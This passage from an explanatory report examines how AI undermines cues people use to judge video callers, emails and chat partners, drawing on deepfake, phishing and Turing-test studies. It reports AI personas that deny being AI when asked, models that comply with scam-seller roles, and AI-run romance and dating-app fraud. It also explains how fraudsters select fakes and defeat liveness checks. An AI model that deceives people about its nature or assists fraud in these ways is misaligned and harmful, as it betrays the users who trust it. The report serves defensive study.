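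But all the faces came from one gang. Suppose the 30% means that three gangs in ten have software good enough to copy anybody, and the other seven never fool anyone. A gang that can copy one colleague can then copy all three, so three faces pass as often as one. The ratio stays at 3.3, and the chance that the request is genuine rises only to 27%. On these made-up numbers, the worker should have left the call still thinking it was probably a fraud. Real cases will fall in between, because a gang may have good footage of one person and poor footage of another.

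The answer from headquarters was different because the gang hadn't supplied it.

American prosecutors describe another case in which one source posed as two. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, reports that three people were charged over a scheme that used deepfake voices and video to impersonate company bosses and lawyers. Brinsa (2026), in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, describes an email from the indictment, sent to an employee of a New York investment bank in October 2024. The email appeared to come from the chief executive, and it came with a nondisclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call. Calling the lawyer would have felt like checking, but the name came from the same email, and the agreement gave the employee a reason not to ask anyone else. No court has convicted the three accused.

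### How well people spot AI-made faces and videos

Two reviews pool the older experiments. *As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found 57% accuracy on deepfake videos, with an uncertainty range that includes 50%, the score for guessing. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of still faces, with 13,197 participants, and found 56% accuracy, slightly but reliably better than guessing. The first review included only high-quality deepfakes, but its searches ended in October 2024.

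Video software has improved a lot since then. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, collected real clips, each showing one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio, and had seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 make matching fakes. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, labelled silent five-second clips as real or fake. Each session had 30 clips, drawn from the new set and two existing deepfake collections. The volunteers caught 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in the two older collections. They correctly labelled about three-quarters of the real clips in each of the three collections.

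Detection rates varied widely by generator. Participants caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3, a free model, had made by animating the first frame of a real video. They also called 24% of the real clips fake, so they evidently couldn't tell the LTX clips from real footage.

These results can be expressed as a likelihood ratio for "it looks real to me", although viewers judged identity in Arisoy's study and authenticity in Shykula's.

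| What viewers saw | Real clips accepted | Fakes accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human look-alikes (Arisoy and colleagues) | 98.2% | 7.7% | 12.7 |
| Deepfakes of famous people (Arisoy and colleagues) | 90.4% | 31.9% | 2.8 |
| An existing set of face swaps and animated faces (Shykula and colleagues) | 75.5% | 25.5% | 3.0 |
| Clips from seven recent generators (Shykula and colleagues) | 76.0% | 47.4% | 1.6 |
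| LTX 2.3 clips made from a real first frame (Shykula and colleagues) | 76.0% | 74.8% | 1.0 |

The bottom rows apply to recordings more than to calls. The three open-source generators took 3 to 33 minutes to make one clip on a powerful chip, which is much too slow for a live conversation. A fraudster on a live call would more likely use face-swapping software, which puts another person's face over the fraudster's as they move. Shykula's participants caught 69% of the clips made with FaceFusion, a free face-swapping tool, but those clips weren't from live calls.

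Knowing a face well did not help viewers reject deepfakes in Arisoy's study. They accepted deepfakes of celebrities more often than deepfakes of actors they had only just met (31.9% against 20.4%), although they were also better at accepting genuine clips of the celebrities. The study also measured eye movements and brain activity, to check whether viewers noticed fakes without being aware of it, and found no significant difference between real and fake clips. The same measurements did differ when the clips showed look-alikes. But with about 20 usable brain recordings, the study could have missed a small effect. Most of its fakes came from an older collection, so newer ones would probably fool more people.

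Confidence is also a poor guide. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people labelled 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes correctly, and their average confidence was the same for both. In another experiment, 973 people each judged 18 silent videos. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) reports the results, which linked overconfidence about spotting AI video to the intention to share the videos.

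People also reject real footage. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 clips of film scenes, history and nature. The viewers called about half of the real nature clips AI-generated, although nothing was wrong with the footage. They correctly identified 43% of the clips that software had made from a written description.

### Hands, blinking and lips

Advice on spotting fakes usually lists visible mistakes. Extra fingers and limbs are probably the best known. Image software learns what a hand looks like from examples, and it can draw each finger convincingly but get the number wrong. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) lists extra limbs, unnatural movement and inconsistent lighting among the flaws that don't occur in recorded video.

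Teeth pose a similar problem, since the software has to draw several nearly identical parts side by side, but newer generators make fewer visible mistakes with them. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 face images from each of five generators. Teeth of the wrong number or shape appeared in 20% to 50% of the images from two generators released in 2021 and 2023, and in none from the generators released in 2024 and 2025. Among images with glasses, more than half from the older generators had mismatched glasses, and none from the newer ones did. The study covered only faces, so it doesn't show when hands improved. Checking the hands doesn't help on a live call with a swapped face, because the fraudster's real hands are on screen.

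Too little blinking used to give away a fake face because early face-swapping software learned from photographs, which rarely show people with their eyes shut. A live swap copies the movements of the person in front of the camera, including the blinks. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) notes that this makes it unsafe to check movement alone, and that earlier researchers had already got past commercial identity checks that relied on it.

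The lips in a fake video can fall out of sync when one program makes the voice, another makes the face, and the two have to be matched. Some newer generators, such as Google's Veo 3, produce the picture and speech together. On a video call, poor lip sync was never a very good sign of a fake, because a slow connection can also put a real colleague's lips out of sync.

Other clues depend on several people sharing a scene. In *Seeing Through Deepfakes* (2025), four students went through 2,000 fakes of groups and reported clues such as people looking in inconsistent directions and faces that didn't move with their bodies. A video meeting puts everyone in a separate window, so a viewer can't check whether they are looking at each other.

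### Asking the caller to turn or cover their face

A more active approach is to ask the caller to do something the software does badly. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed requests such as turning the head to an oblique angle or holding a hand in front of the face. These exposed weaknesses in the software at the time. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) reports that its researchers could make a realistic live fake with negligible distortion as long as the face stayed toward the camera. A hand caused trouble because the software painted the new face over a region that now included fingers.

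Firc and colleagues tested these requests in 108 live sessions, with six volunteers appearing either as themselves or behind a face swap. They measured how well a detection program could tell the two apart. Its score is the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip, so 0.5 is guessing. Against the face-swapping tool FaceFusion, the program scored 0.91 when people held still and 0.84 when they covered part of the face. The drop is probably due to a FaceFusion option that leaves objects in front of the face unaltered, which the researchers had switched on, but they didn't run the test with it off. Head turns raised the score slightly against FaceFusion and more against a second tool, DeepFaceLive (from 0.85 to 0.93), but with six people either gain could be chance.

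A series of random requests worked best, scoring 0.99 when averaged over the whole series, compared with 0.88 for holding still. These scores come from a program, and a person watching a small window on a laptop may notice much less. The fakes also took about half a second to a second longer to complete each action, a delay most people would blame on the connection.

So about four years after researchers proposed the hand test, it did worse than no test at all against one free tool.

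### Why a well-known tell expires

Developers remove most tells, such as extra fingers, to satisfy ordinary customers, without thinking about fraud. Fraudsters don't have to wait for the software to improve. Arisoy and colleagues point out that an attacker could show candidate fakes to test viewers and keep the ones that pass. A published list of tells makes this easier, since anyone can discard the clips with six fingers and send the rest. Checking the hands can then fail to expose a fake even though the software still often gets them wrong.

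An outdated sign of fakery can do harm, because people treat its absence as reassurance. Suppose 60% of fake videos and 1% of real ones show odd hands. Normal hands are then about 2.5 times as likely in a real video as in a fake one (99% versus 40%). If only 2% of fakes show odd hands, normal hands are almost equally likely in both (99% versus 98%). Someone who still checks the hands will nearly always find them normal and feel safer without good reason.

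Newer image generators can introduce new tells. Guo and colleagues found an overly perfect, idealised look in more than half of the images from the two newest generators and in none from the older three, which probably explains why newer faces weren't always harder to spot. Before any training, their 524 participants judged single images correctly about 57% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2 (2020), 89% when they came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) and 78% when they were made through GPT-5. But the researchers didn't select among the images, whereas a fraudster can generate fifty and use the one that looks least idealised.

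A request can still expose a fake caller after everyone knows about it if it is easy for a real caller to meet and hard for a fake one, which is Spence's condition for an honest signal. Covering the face with a hand met that condition until face-swapping tools could leave the hand unaltered. A random series of actions should work for longer than one well-known gesture because the software has to handle all of them, but Firc and colleagues advise retesting the actions whenever the attack tools change, which few people on a work call will have done.

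## "A person wrote this email": fluent text as a sign of a sincere sender

An email has no voice or face, so people judge a stranger largely by the words. Most people take bad spelling as a sign of fraud and good prose as a sign of a real institution. They assume that someone who mentions their latest project knows them, and that someone who has written a long, careful letter is sincere. These rules of thumb worked because good writing took skill, research and time, which a fraudster with thousands of targets couldn't put into each email. AI can now do the research and the writing for a few cents an email.

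### Why fraud emails were crude

Many scam emails were badly written because the fraudsters wrote poor English. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) proposed that scam emails may also be unconvincing because an email most people laugh at can earn more than a convincing one.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote about emails in which a stranger offers a share of a hidden fortune and then asks for money in advance to release it. On a website that catalogues these emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. By 2011, Google was suggesting "Nigerian scam" to people who typed "Nigeria". Since the fortune was invented, the senders could just as easily have claimed to be in another country, such as Portugal.

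Herley's explanation starts with the fraudster's labour. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but each reply starts a long correspondence. Some of the people who reply eventually pay. Others see through the story or back out at the last step, and the fraudster has wasted the effort. In simplified form:

profit = (P × G) − (Q × C)

P is the number of people who reply and eventually pay, and G is the net gain from each. Q is the number who reply but never pay, and C is the cost of corresponding with each. Herley guessed that perhaps one person in 10,000, or fewer, would fall for this scam. At that rate, a fraudster who got a reply from everyone would profit only if G were more than 9,999 times C. The fraudster therefore needs an opening email that puts off nearly everyone who won't pay.

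Suppose a fraudster emails a million people, 100 of whom would each pay $2,000 if drawn in. A plausible email gets replies from 90 of those 100 and from 20,000 other people. An outlandish one gets replies from 40 of the 100 and from 500 others.

| Email | Payers who reply | Others who reply | Profit if each wasted correspondence costs $20 | Profit if it costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 90 | 20,000 | −$220,000 | $160,000 |
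| Outlandish | 40 | 500 | $70,000 | $79,500 |

With these numbers, the outlandish email is the better choice for the fraudster when a wasted correspondence costs more than about $5. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues paid about four cents for each email that their AI system researched and wrote. At that price, a correspondence of 25 emails costs $1, so the fraudster does better with the plausible email, which also harms more than twice as many people.

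Fraudsters still have other costs, such as recruiting people to move stolen money. But they incur most of these only when a victim has paid or is about to, so the costs reduce G and give fraudsters little reason to put anyone off. AI also weakens a defence Herley recommended, wasting fraudsters' time with replies from people who would never pay. These replies do much less damage when software answers them.

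Herley's argument is a model that he didn't test on fraudsters' accounts. It concerns the far-fetched story and the mention of Nigeria. Spelling mistakes could put off careful readers in the same way, but he doesn't claim that fraudsters make them on purpose. Whether the cause was poor English or a deliberate filter, people who learned to recognize scams by their crudeness were relying on something fraudsters could change.

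### Can readers tell who wrote a text?

Readers who can no longer rely on bad spelling may look for signs that a machine wrote the email. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports six experiments on how well people do this. In them, 4,600 people read self-descriptions like those on dating sites, Airbnb and freelancing sites. Real users had written some of them, and the researchers generated the rest with GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, after training them on real profiles.

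In the three main experiments, people identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. A cash bonus for accuracy didn't help, and neither did telling people after each answer whether they were right.

The readers agreed with each other more often than they would by chance, so they seemed to share some rules, many of which were wrong. They took grammatical mistakes, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, although all three were more common in the human texts. They treated "I", contractions and family topics as signs of a human author, but these were poor guides. Repetition and nonsense were real signs of AI at the time, and a simple rule based on those two alone would have been right in 59% of cases.

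Jakesch and colleagues then exploited the mistakes. They trained software to predict which profiles readers would judge human, generated a large number of profiles, and kept the fifth that scored highest. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. The likelihood ratio of "this sounds like a person" was therefore about 0.8. A reader who started from even odds and then judged a profile human should have been only 44% sure that a person wrote it.

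The researchers suggested that AI systems could write in a recognisable dialect, an "AI accent", so readers would know the source without a label. This might work for a company's customer-service chatbot. It wouldn't protect anyone from fraudsters, who would choose a system without the accent or tell one that has it to drop it.

Later studies found large differences between readers. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked nine people to label magazine and newspaper articles as human or AI. The four who rarely or never used AI for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also 52% of the human ones. The five who often used it for writing correctly identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled only 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of those five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

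The frequent users knew which words AI overused, such as "crucial" and "testament", and recognised its formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. The others suspected any fancy word and any neutral tone. With only five people, the study shows that some people have this skill but not how many. The skill can also fail on newer models. One of the five identified 87% to 100% of the AI-written articles in the first three tests, but only 17% of those from a newer OpenAI model, o1-pro, and none after the researchers had prompted that model to sound more human.

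Software now recognizes AI-written text better than most readers do. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave leading AI models a single text and simply asked whether a person or an AI wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people. But the texts averaged 751 words, and a phishing email may have fewer than 150, which gives a detector less evidence.

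Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be little help to someone deciding whether to trust an email, because honest people also write with AI. Suppose AI wrote 90% of phishing emails and half of genuine ones. Knowing that AI wrote a particular email would then multiply the odds that it was phishing by only 1.8. The reader needs to know what the sender wants and whether the sender is who they claim to be.

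Software can also help spot phishing. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, how suspicious various emails were. It flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 genuine ones. Eighteen genuine emails are too few to rule out frequent false alarms, since a true rate as high as 15% could still have produced none.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

Several research teams have sent people simulated phishing emails and counted how many clicked the link. These trials can show whether AI writes as persuasively as a person, and whether personal details make its emails more effective.

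In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) compared phishing emails written by GPT-4 and by a communications professional, without research on individual recipients. They worked with the security team at a large university in Texas to send the emails to 9,129 staff and student workers. Both writers had the same instructions, and the researchers lightly edited the professional's emails so that the subject, sender and urgency matched. About 12.2% of recipients clicked on the AI emails and 10.9% on the professional's.

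The supposed sender mattered much more than the real author. About 21% of recipients clicked when the email seemed to come from their supervisor, whoever wrote it, and under 5% when a colleague they didn't know offered them a job. GPT-4 drew clearly more clicks only with an email about solar eclipse glasses (10.3% against 6.7%). Because each author wrote just one email on each subject, that gap may reflect those two emails more than a general difference in skill.

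Heiding and colleagues tested spear phishing, in which the fraudster tailors the email to the recipient. Their AI system searched the web for information about each person, wrote a profile, and used it to write an email, such as an invitation to collaborate on the person's own research topic. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and divided them into four groups, each sent a different kind of email. The click rates were 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for both those written by human experts and the fully automated ones, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked.

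These figures are imprecise because each group had only about 25 people. A measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 71%. The participants had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, so they were expecting messages from strangers about their interests. The comparison with human experts was uneven too, because the experts sent the same email to everyone in their group while the AI wrote a new one for each person.

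*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest trial of personalised emails. The researchers sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university and found public information about roughly half of them. Of those who received a personalised AI email, 10.0% clicked, compared with 3.7% for a generic AI email and 4.1% for a generic human one. A senior researcher also spent seven minutes writing each of 100 personalised emails, and 24.2% of their recipients clicked.

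| Trial | People | Generic phishing email | AI-written email | Email by a skilled person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Bethany and colleagues | 9,129 | not tested | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 3.7–4.1% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The top row comes from *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment by Heiding and others, in which emails written with GPT alone did much worse than those designed by hand. Rates aren't comparable across rows because the people, the stories and the warnings differed. For instance, Czybik's participants received notice of a phishing exercise and training materials a week before the emails began.

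The two spear-phishing trials seem to disagree about whether AI has caught up with skilled people. Czybik's is the fairer comparison, because the human author tailored every email and worked from the same kind of information as the software. But with only 100 emails, the true rate for the human author could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. The researchers also used free models small enough to run on their own hardware, assuming that criminals would avoid leaving traces with a commercial provider. When they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles. Fraudsters using stronger models could probably close much of the gap.

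Czybik's 4,010 generated emails cost about $120. At a 10% click rate, they would get about 400 clicks at 30 cents each. A person writing by hand at the researcher's pace and success rate would need more than 190 hours to get as many.

None of these trials measured stolen money, and a click doesn't always lead to a loss. In Bethany's trial, fewer than half of those who clicked went on to enter their login details. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but they left out the labour of turning clicks into stolen money, so they probably overestimated the profits. Herley's argument depends partly on that labour, and the trials don't show how much of it AI can do.

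### What a personal detail is worth

Personal details also made people less suspicious in another study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026). Participants rated AI-written emails based on people's public social media posts as less suspicious than real phishing samples. Seven of the ten emails rated most suspicious had little personal detail, compared with two of the ten rated least suspicious.

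Specific details about the recipient used to be good evidence that an email was genuine. Czybik and colleagues cite a finding by the security firm Barracuda Networks that spear phishing made up only 0.1% of phishing emails, although it was linked to 66% of data breaches. Suppose 30% of genuine emails from strangers mention something specific about the recipient, compared with 0.1% of phishing emails. Such a detail would then be about 300 times as likely in a genuine email as in a phishing email. If AI raised the share of phishing emails with such details to 30%, they would be equally likely in both.

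In Czybik's trial, the people with the most public information online were the least likely to click on the personalised emails. The software tended to paraphrase that information into something vague, whereas it used the facts directly when it had only a few. Better models may not have this weakness.

AI can also identify who wrote unsigned text. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2, a 2026 model from Anthropic, correctly attributed 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public, using only their text. A fraudster could use the same ability to mention something the recipient believes only a colleague could know.

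Effort as a sign of sincerity has the same weakness, though it is harder to test and none of these trials isolated it. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research and write a personalised email by hand. At the average American wage they used, that labour cost about $19, compared with four cents for the AI version. When a carefully researched letter took half an hour of someone's time, it was a fair sign that the writer cared about the answer. Honest writers lose something too. Employers began to give less weight to cover letters after applicants got an AI writing tool, and a person who spends an evening on a letter of apology can't easily prove it to someone who knows that software could have written it in seconds.

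### What workplaces tell their staff

Some workplace advice still tells people to look for poor writing. At the university where Bethany and colleagues ran their trial, weekly safety tips warned staff about urgency, requests to call back, and "suspicious context and grammar structure". After the trial, the researchers surveyed people who had entered their login details. All but one of the 34 who answered said they had checked the email first, and some had looked for typos and misspellings, which an AI email would rarely contain. Some may have been embarrassed to admit that they hadn't checked, but the answers suggest that clean spelling reassured people who were trying to be careful.

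The sender's university address reassured recipients most. The trial imitated a fraudster who had taken over a colleague's account, so the address was no protection either.

BIFOLD, a Berlin institute where some of Czybik's team work, now recommends training people to expect attacks that look personal. It also recommends making it harder to link public information to individuals, and setting up systems on the assumption that some accounts will be compromised anyway, a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone judging an email correctly.

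Bethany and colleagues suggested that email systems could tag messages that seem AI-written, as many workplaces already tag messages from outside. This would have made more sense when few honest people wrote with AI. In an office where half the staff draft their emails with it, the tag would appear on half the genuine messages, and people would soon learn to ignore it.

### Honest writers taken for machines

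Suspicion of fluent writing also hurts people who wrote every word themselves. Russell's four inexperienced readers wrongly labeled about 52% of the human articles as AI-generated, and they rated their certainty at four out of five on average. A teacher who judged essays that way would falsely accuse about half of the honest students.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews in which readers suspect that AI wrote a book. The study leaves open whether these reviewers recognise AI writing or misjudge human authors, but the reviews affect the authors in either case.

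A good detector makes far fewer false accusations than an inexperienced reader. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and people mocked the magazine for trusting the answer. The author was later cleared of misconduct. Desai and colleagues say *Granta* was only a few months early, because the latest models are good enough to detect AI writing. That may be true of the average text, but their figures for recent writing are less reassuring. The models flagged as AI between 0.5% and 5% of news articles that were published after the models' release and that a commercial detector labelled human. Some of those articles may have been AI-written, but nobody could check.

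People writing in a second language are at particular risk of being mistaken for AI. Jakesch's readers took grammatical mistakes, which people used to associate with fraud, as a sign of AI. If a writer uses a chatbot to correct those mistakes, the text may pick up the vocabulary that experienced readers and detectors look for.

Detection software can judge wording and ideas separately if asked to. When a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or polished the text, Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the wording to AI 81% of the time and the ideas to the person 99% of the time. In the most lightly edited group of these texts, AI had typically changed just 2% of the words. A job applicant who writes a letter in her second language and has a chatbot correct the grammar could therefore fail a test that judges only the wording, even though the letter's content is true and her own.

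## "There is a person on the other end": chat partners, companions and advisers

A fake friend, unlike a fake email, has to keep answering, and until a few years ago no program could keep up a conversation for long. People therefore had good reason to assume that anyone who chatted with them for weeks was a person. They also assumed that someone so patient cared about them, that someone so confident had checked the facts, and that someone who saw them in danger would act.

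The first assumption fails when software poses as a person, but the others can fail even when the user knows they are talking to a chatbot.

### Five minutes with a stranger

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then tries to identify the person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a recent version with nearly 500 participants. Judges chatted with both partners on a split screen for five minutes before choosing. They picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, as the human 73% of the time. Their judgments were therefore correct in only 27% of those games, worse than chance. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time, which could be due to chance.

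Both models had instructions to play a particular character. Without them, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human only 36% of the time and Llama 38%. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. A fraudster can write such instructions in a few minutes, so the lower figures are not very reassuring. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, said that the models won by making the mistakes a person would make, so quizzing a stranger on general knowledge is unlikely to help.

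The judges had only five minutes, split between two chats. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports that the models' margin was narrower when the researchers allowed 15 minutes, and that another team's three-way game had a contrasting result. But even in the longer games, the judges only got closer to 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested whether judges could tell a person from a model in Finnish, a small language. In 36 games, the judges' final answers were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, and three judges couldn't decide. With so few games, the true success rate among judges who chose could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The researchers had predicted that judges would beat chance because the model would have to imitate a Finn.

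Human judges do better with speech, correctly classifying about 73% of spoken dialogues in *Human or Machine?* (2026). Nine AI models averaged 45% on the same task, so asking software for a second opinion would have made the judgments less accurate.

Imitating a particular person to that person's friends is a different problem. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and tested it on 20 friends and colleagues. When the system competed with a friend imitating the researcher, the judges mistook the system for the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the actual researcher, they chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds, but chance could explain both results.

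The game's rules also banned the kind of question that would help a friend most, such as what the other person gave them for their last birthday. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which imitations did much better with strangers than with people who knew the target. Shared memories give friends some protection that people meeting online for the first time don't have.

### A week of messages

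*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a real fraud. It studies romance-baiting, in which a fraudster befriends or courts someone by text for weeks and then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency investment.

The researchers asked 22 volunteers to chat with two new people on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each, over seven days. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in the fraudsters' methods. The other was software built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. It broke long replies into short bursts, added small typos, waited a few minutes before answering and went offline at night. If a volunteer fell silent, it sent a friendly message. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform.

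Volunteers trusted the AI partner more, and 46% installed the app it suggested, compared with 18% for the human partner. In a group of 22, that is ten people against four. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. The human partners did this as part of their normal duties and lacked a professional fraudster's months of practice. The study is good evidence that software could befriend people over a week at least as well as a briefly trained person, but weaker evidence that it would beat an experienced criminal.

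One volunteer did suspect the AI partner, "because of how nice and caring his answers are", and asked whether he was using AI. The partner said he was typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed it. In a separate test, Gressel and colleagues had three commercial models play the same kind of character, asked them directly, 300 times in all, whether they were AI, and never got an admission. Someone who asks a chat partner this question is relying on the partner to answer truthfully, much as the bank employee in the New York case would have relied on the lawyer named in the fraudster's own email.

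At the end of the week, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because people reinterpret odd moments once they know there was something to find. But hindsight alone wouldn't have shown them which partner to pick, so the clues must have been there. The software had once forgotten a volunteer's name and another time introduced itself again, but the volunteers accepted its apology for being forgetful.

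Prior odds probably explain much of the difference. Suppose someone notices a clue that is five times as common in chatbots as in people. If they believe one stranger in 100 online is a chatbot, the clue raises the probability that they are talking to one to only about 5%, and forgetfulness is still the better explanation. If they know that one of two partners is a chatbot, the same clue raises it to 83%. A person with a single new friend has no such warning and no second partner to compare.

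### Who does the typing in a romance scam

Herley argued that scammers send crude emails to avoid spending time on people who would never pay. That problem is extreme in romance-baiting, and criminal syndicates have dealt with it by using forced labour. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on contacting victims and winning their trust, mostly by following scripts.

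All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 on said they used ChatGPT daily to translate, polish messages and draft replies. None described a scam that ran without people. Insiders said the main obstacle to running one was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than a commercial model.

That has probably changed. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, measured the cost of an AI-run romance scam in a simulated online environment. Medium-sized open models, which anyone can download and run, cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human labour. Very small models weren't capable enough. The safeguards of the most advanced commercial models remained effective, which gives those models an advantage over the workers they would replace, because a trafficked worker who refuses to write to a victim faces violence.

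Safeguards worked less well against a smaller fraud. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested the "free item, just pay delivery" trick common on buy-and-sell sites. The researchers gave ten commercially hosted models ordinary instructions to play the seller and did not try to bypass their safeguards. Eight complied in almost every conversation. The buyers paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, but they were also AI models, so this is weak evidence of how often real shoppers would pay. The experiment cost at most $18, or about 1.5 cents per conversation. In Herley's terms, the cost of a wasted correspondence has fallen almost to nothing, at least for a scam that takes only a few messages.

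Criminals have started to replace human chat partners with AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists a network of fake dating apps among the operations the company shut down. More than 4,700 AI personas on the apps interacted with 25,000 people, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such operations are. In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia and aimed at young men in Indonesia, that used both an automated chatbot and people typing requests into ChatGPT.

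iMagazine's *Przerażająca ewolucja oszustw randkowych* (2026), a Polish account of the dating-app case, explains what the remaining workers did. There were about three bots for every person. The bots handled the conversations and called in a human when a victim grew suspicious and asked for a live video call or an unusual photograph. The worker appeared on camera for a few seconds, and then the bot took over again.

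The video call is a disconnected cue, like the glance of someone sitting in a self-driving car. The victim wanted to know whether the person who had been writing for weeks existed, but the call showed only that the operation had somebody to put in front of a camera. Because the face is real, looking for signs of a deepfake won't reveal anything.

### Patience from a known chatbot

Telling people that they are talking to an AI removes the deception, but much of the feeling of closeness remains. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students in Germany exchange answers to a series of questions with a stranger. The stranger's answers had been written beforehand, either by real students or by PaLM 2, an older Google model playing invented students.

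Students who believed their partner was human felt closer to the AI than to real students when the conversation involved personal questions (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-point scale). With small talk there was no significant difference. The AI's personal answers scored about 18% higher on a measure of self-disclosure that counts words about oneself, emotions and relationships, and participants opened up more in return.

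Between people, telling a stranger something private is a modest signal of trust, because the stranger could laugh at it or repeat it. An invented student has no real secrets, so in Spence's terms the software can send the same signal without risking anything. Readers still responded as if it had taken a risk.

Students who knew from the start that they would be talking to an AI wrote shorter replies and felt less close to their partner at the end. Even so, their closeness rose by about 1.0 point over the conversation, compared with 1.2 for those who believed they were talking to a person. Kleinert and colleagues measured a single session of about 15 minutes and excluded people with mental health problems, who may react differently. *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2026) found that people's reactions depended on how good and how human-like the replies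 seemed.

Many people get something good from these conversations. In *The AI Empathy Paradox*, Inzlicht describes four studies by Joshua Wenger and others in which participants could choose between an empathetic reply from a person and one from ChatGPT. They chose the person 57% to 62% of the time, but rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and better at making them feel heard. One of Gressel's volunteers described the AI partner as "a very good listener". For a widower who can't sleep at three in the morning and has nobody to ring, feeling heard by a chatbot is better than lying awake alone.

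The chatbot can give him that comfort without caring about him. Its lack of care matters when he relies on it to do what a caring friend does between conversations, like noticing that he has stopped eating or telling his daughter.

### Whether anyone would step in

People expect a friend, a teacher or even a stranger to act if they seem to be in danger. A company can build a similar response into a chatbot, but it takes deliberate work. In Gressel's experiment, software scanned every message for signs of distress or self-harm, a researcher read the conversations twice a day, and the team had a plan for phoning a volunteer, ending the chats and involving campus counsellors. The team never needed to use the plan. A user of a companion app can't tell from the conversation whether the company has taken all of these precautions or none.

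Off-the-shelf filters are a poor substitute. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran them through moderation tools from Meta, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's tool flagged the most, 18.8%, and every flag was a false alarm. In one case, it classed a message that affectionately teased the victim about being awkward as harassment. Each tool examined one message at a time, and each message was friendly. The test did not measure how well such tools catch a user who writes openly about suicide, but it shows that a harmful relationship can develop without a single message that looks harmful. In the compounds, a more senior person does eventually join the conversation, but only to take the money.

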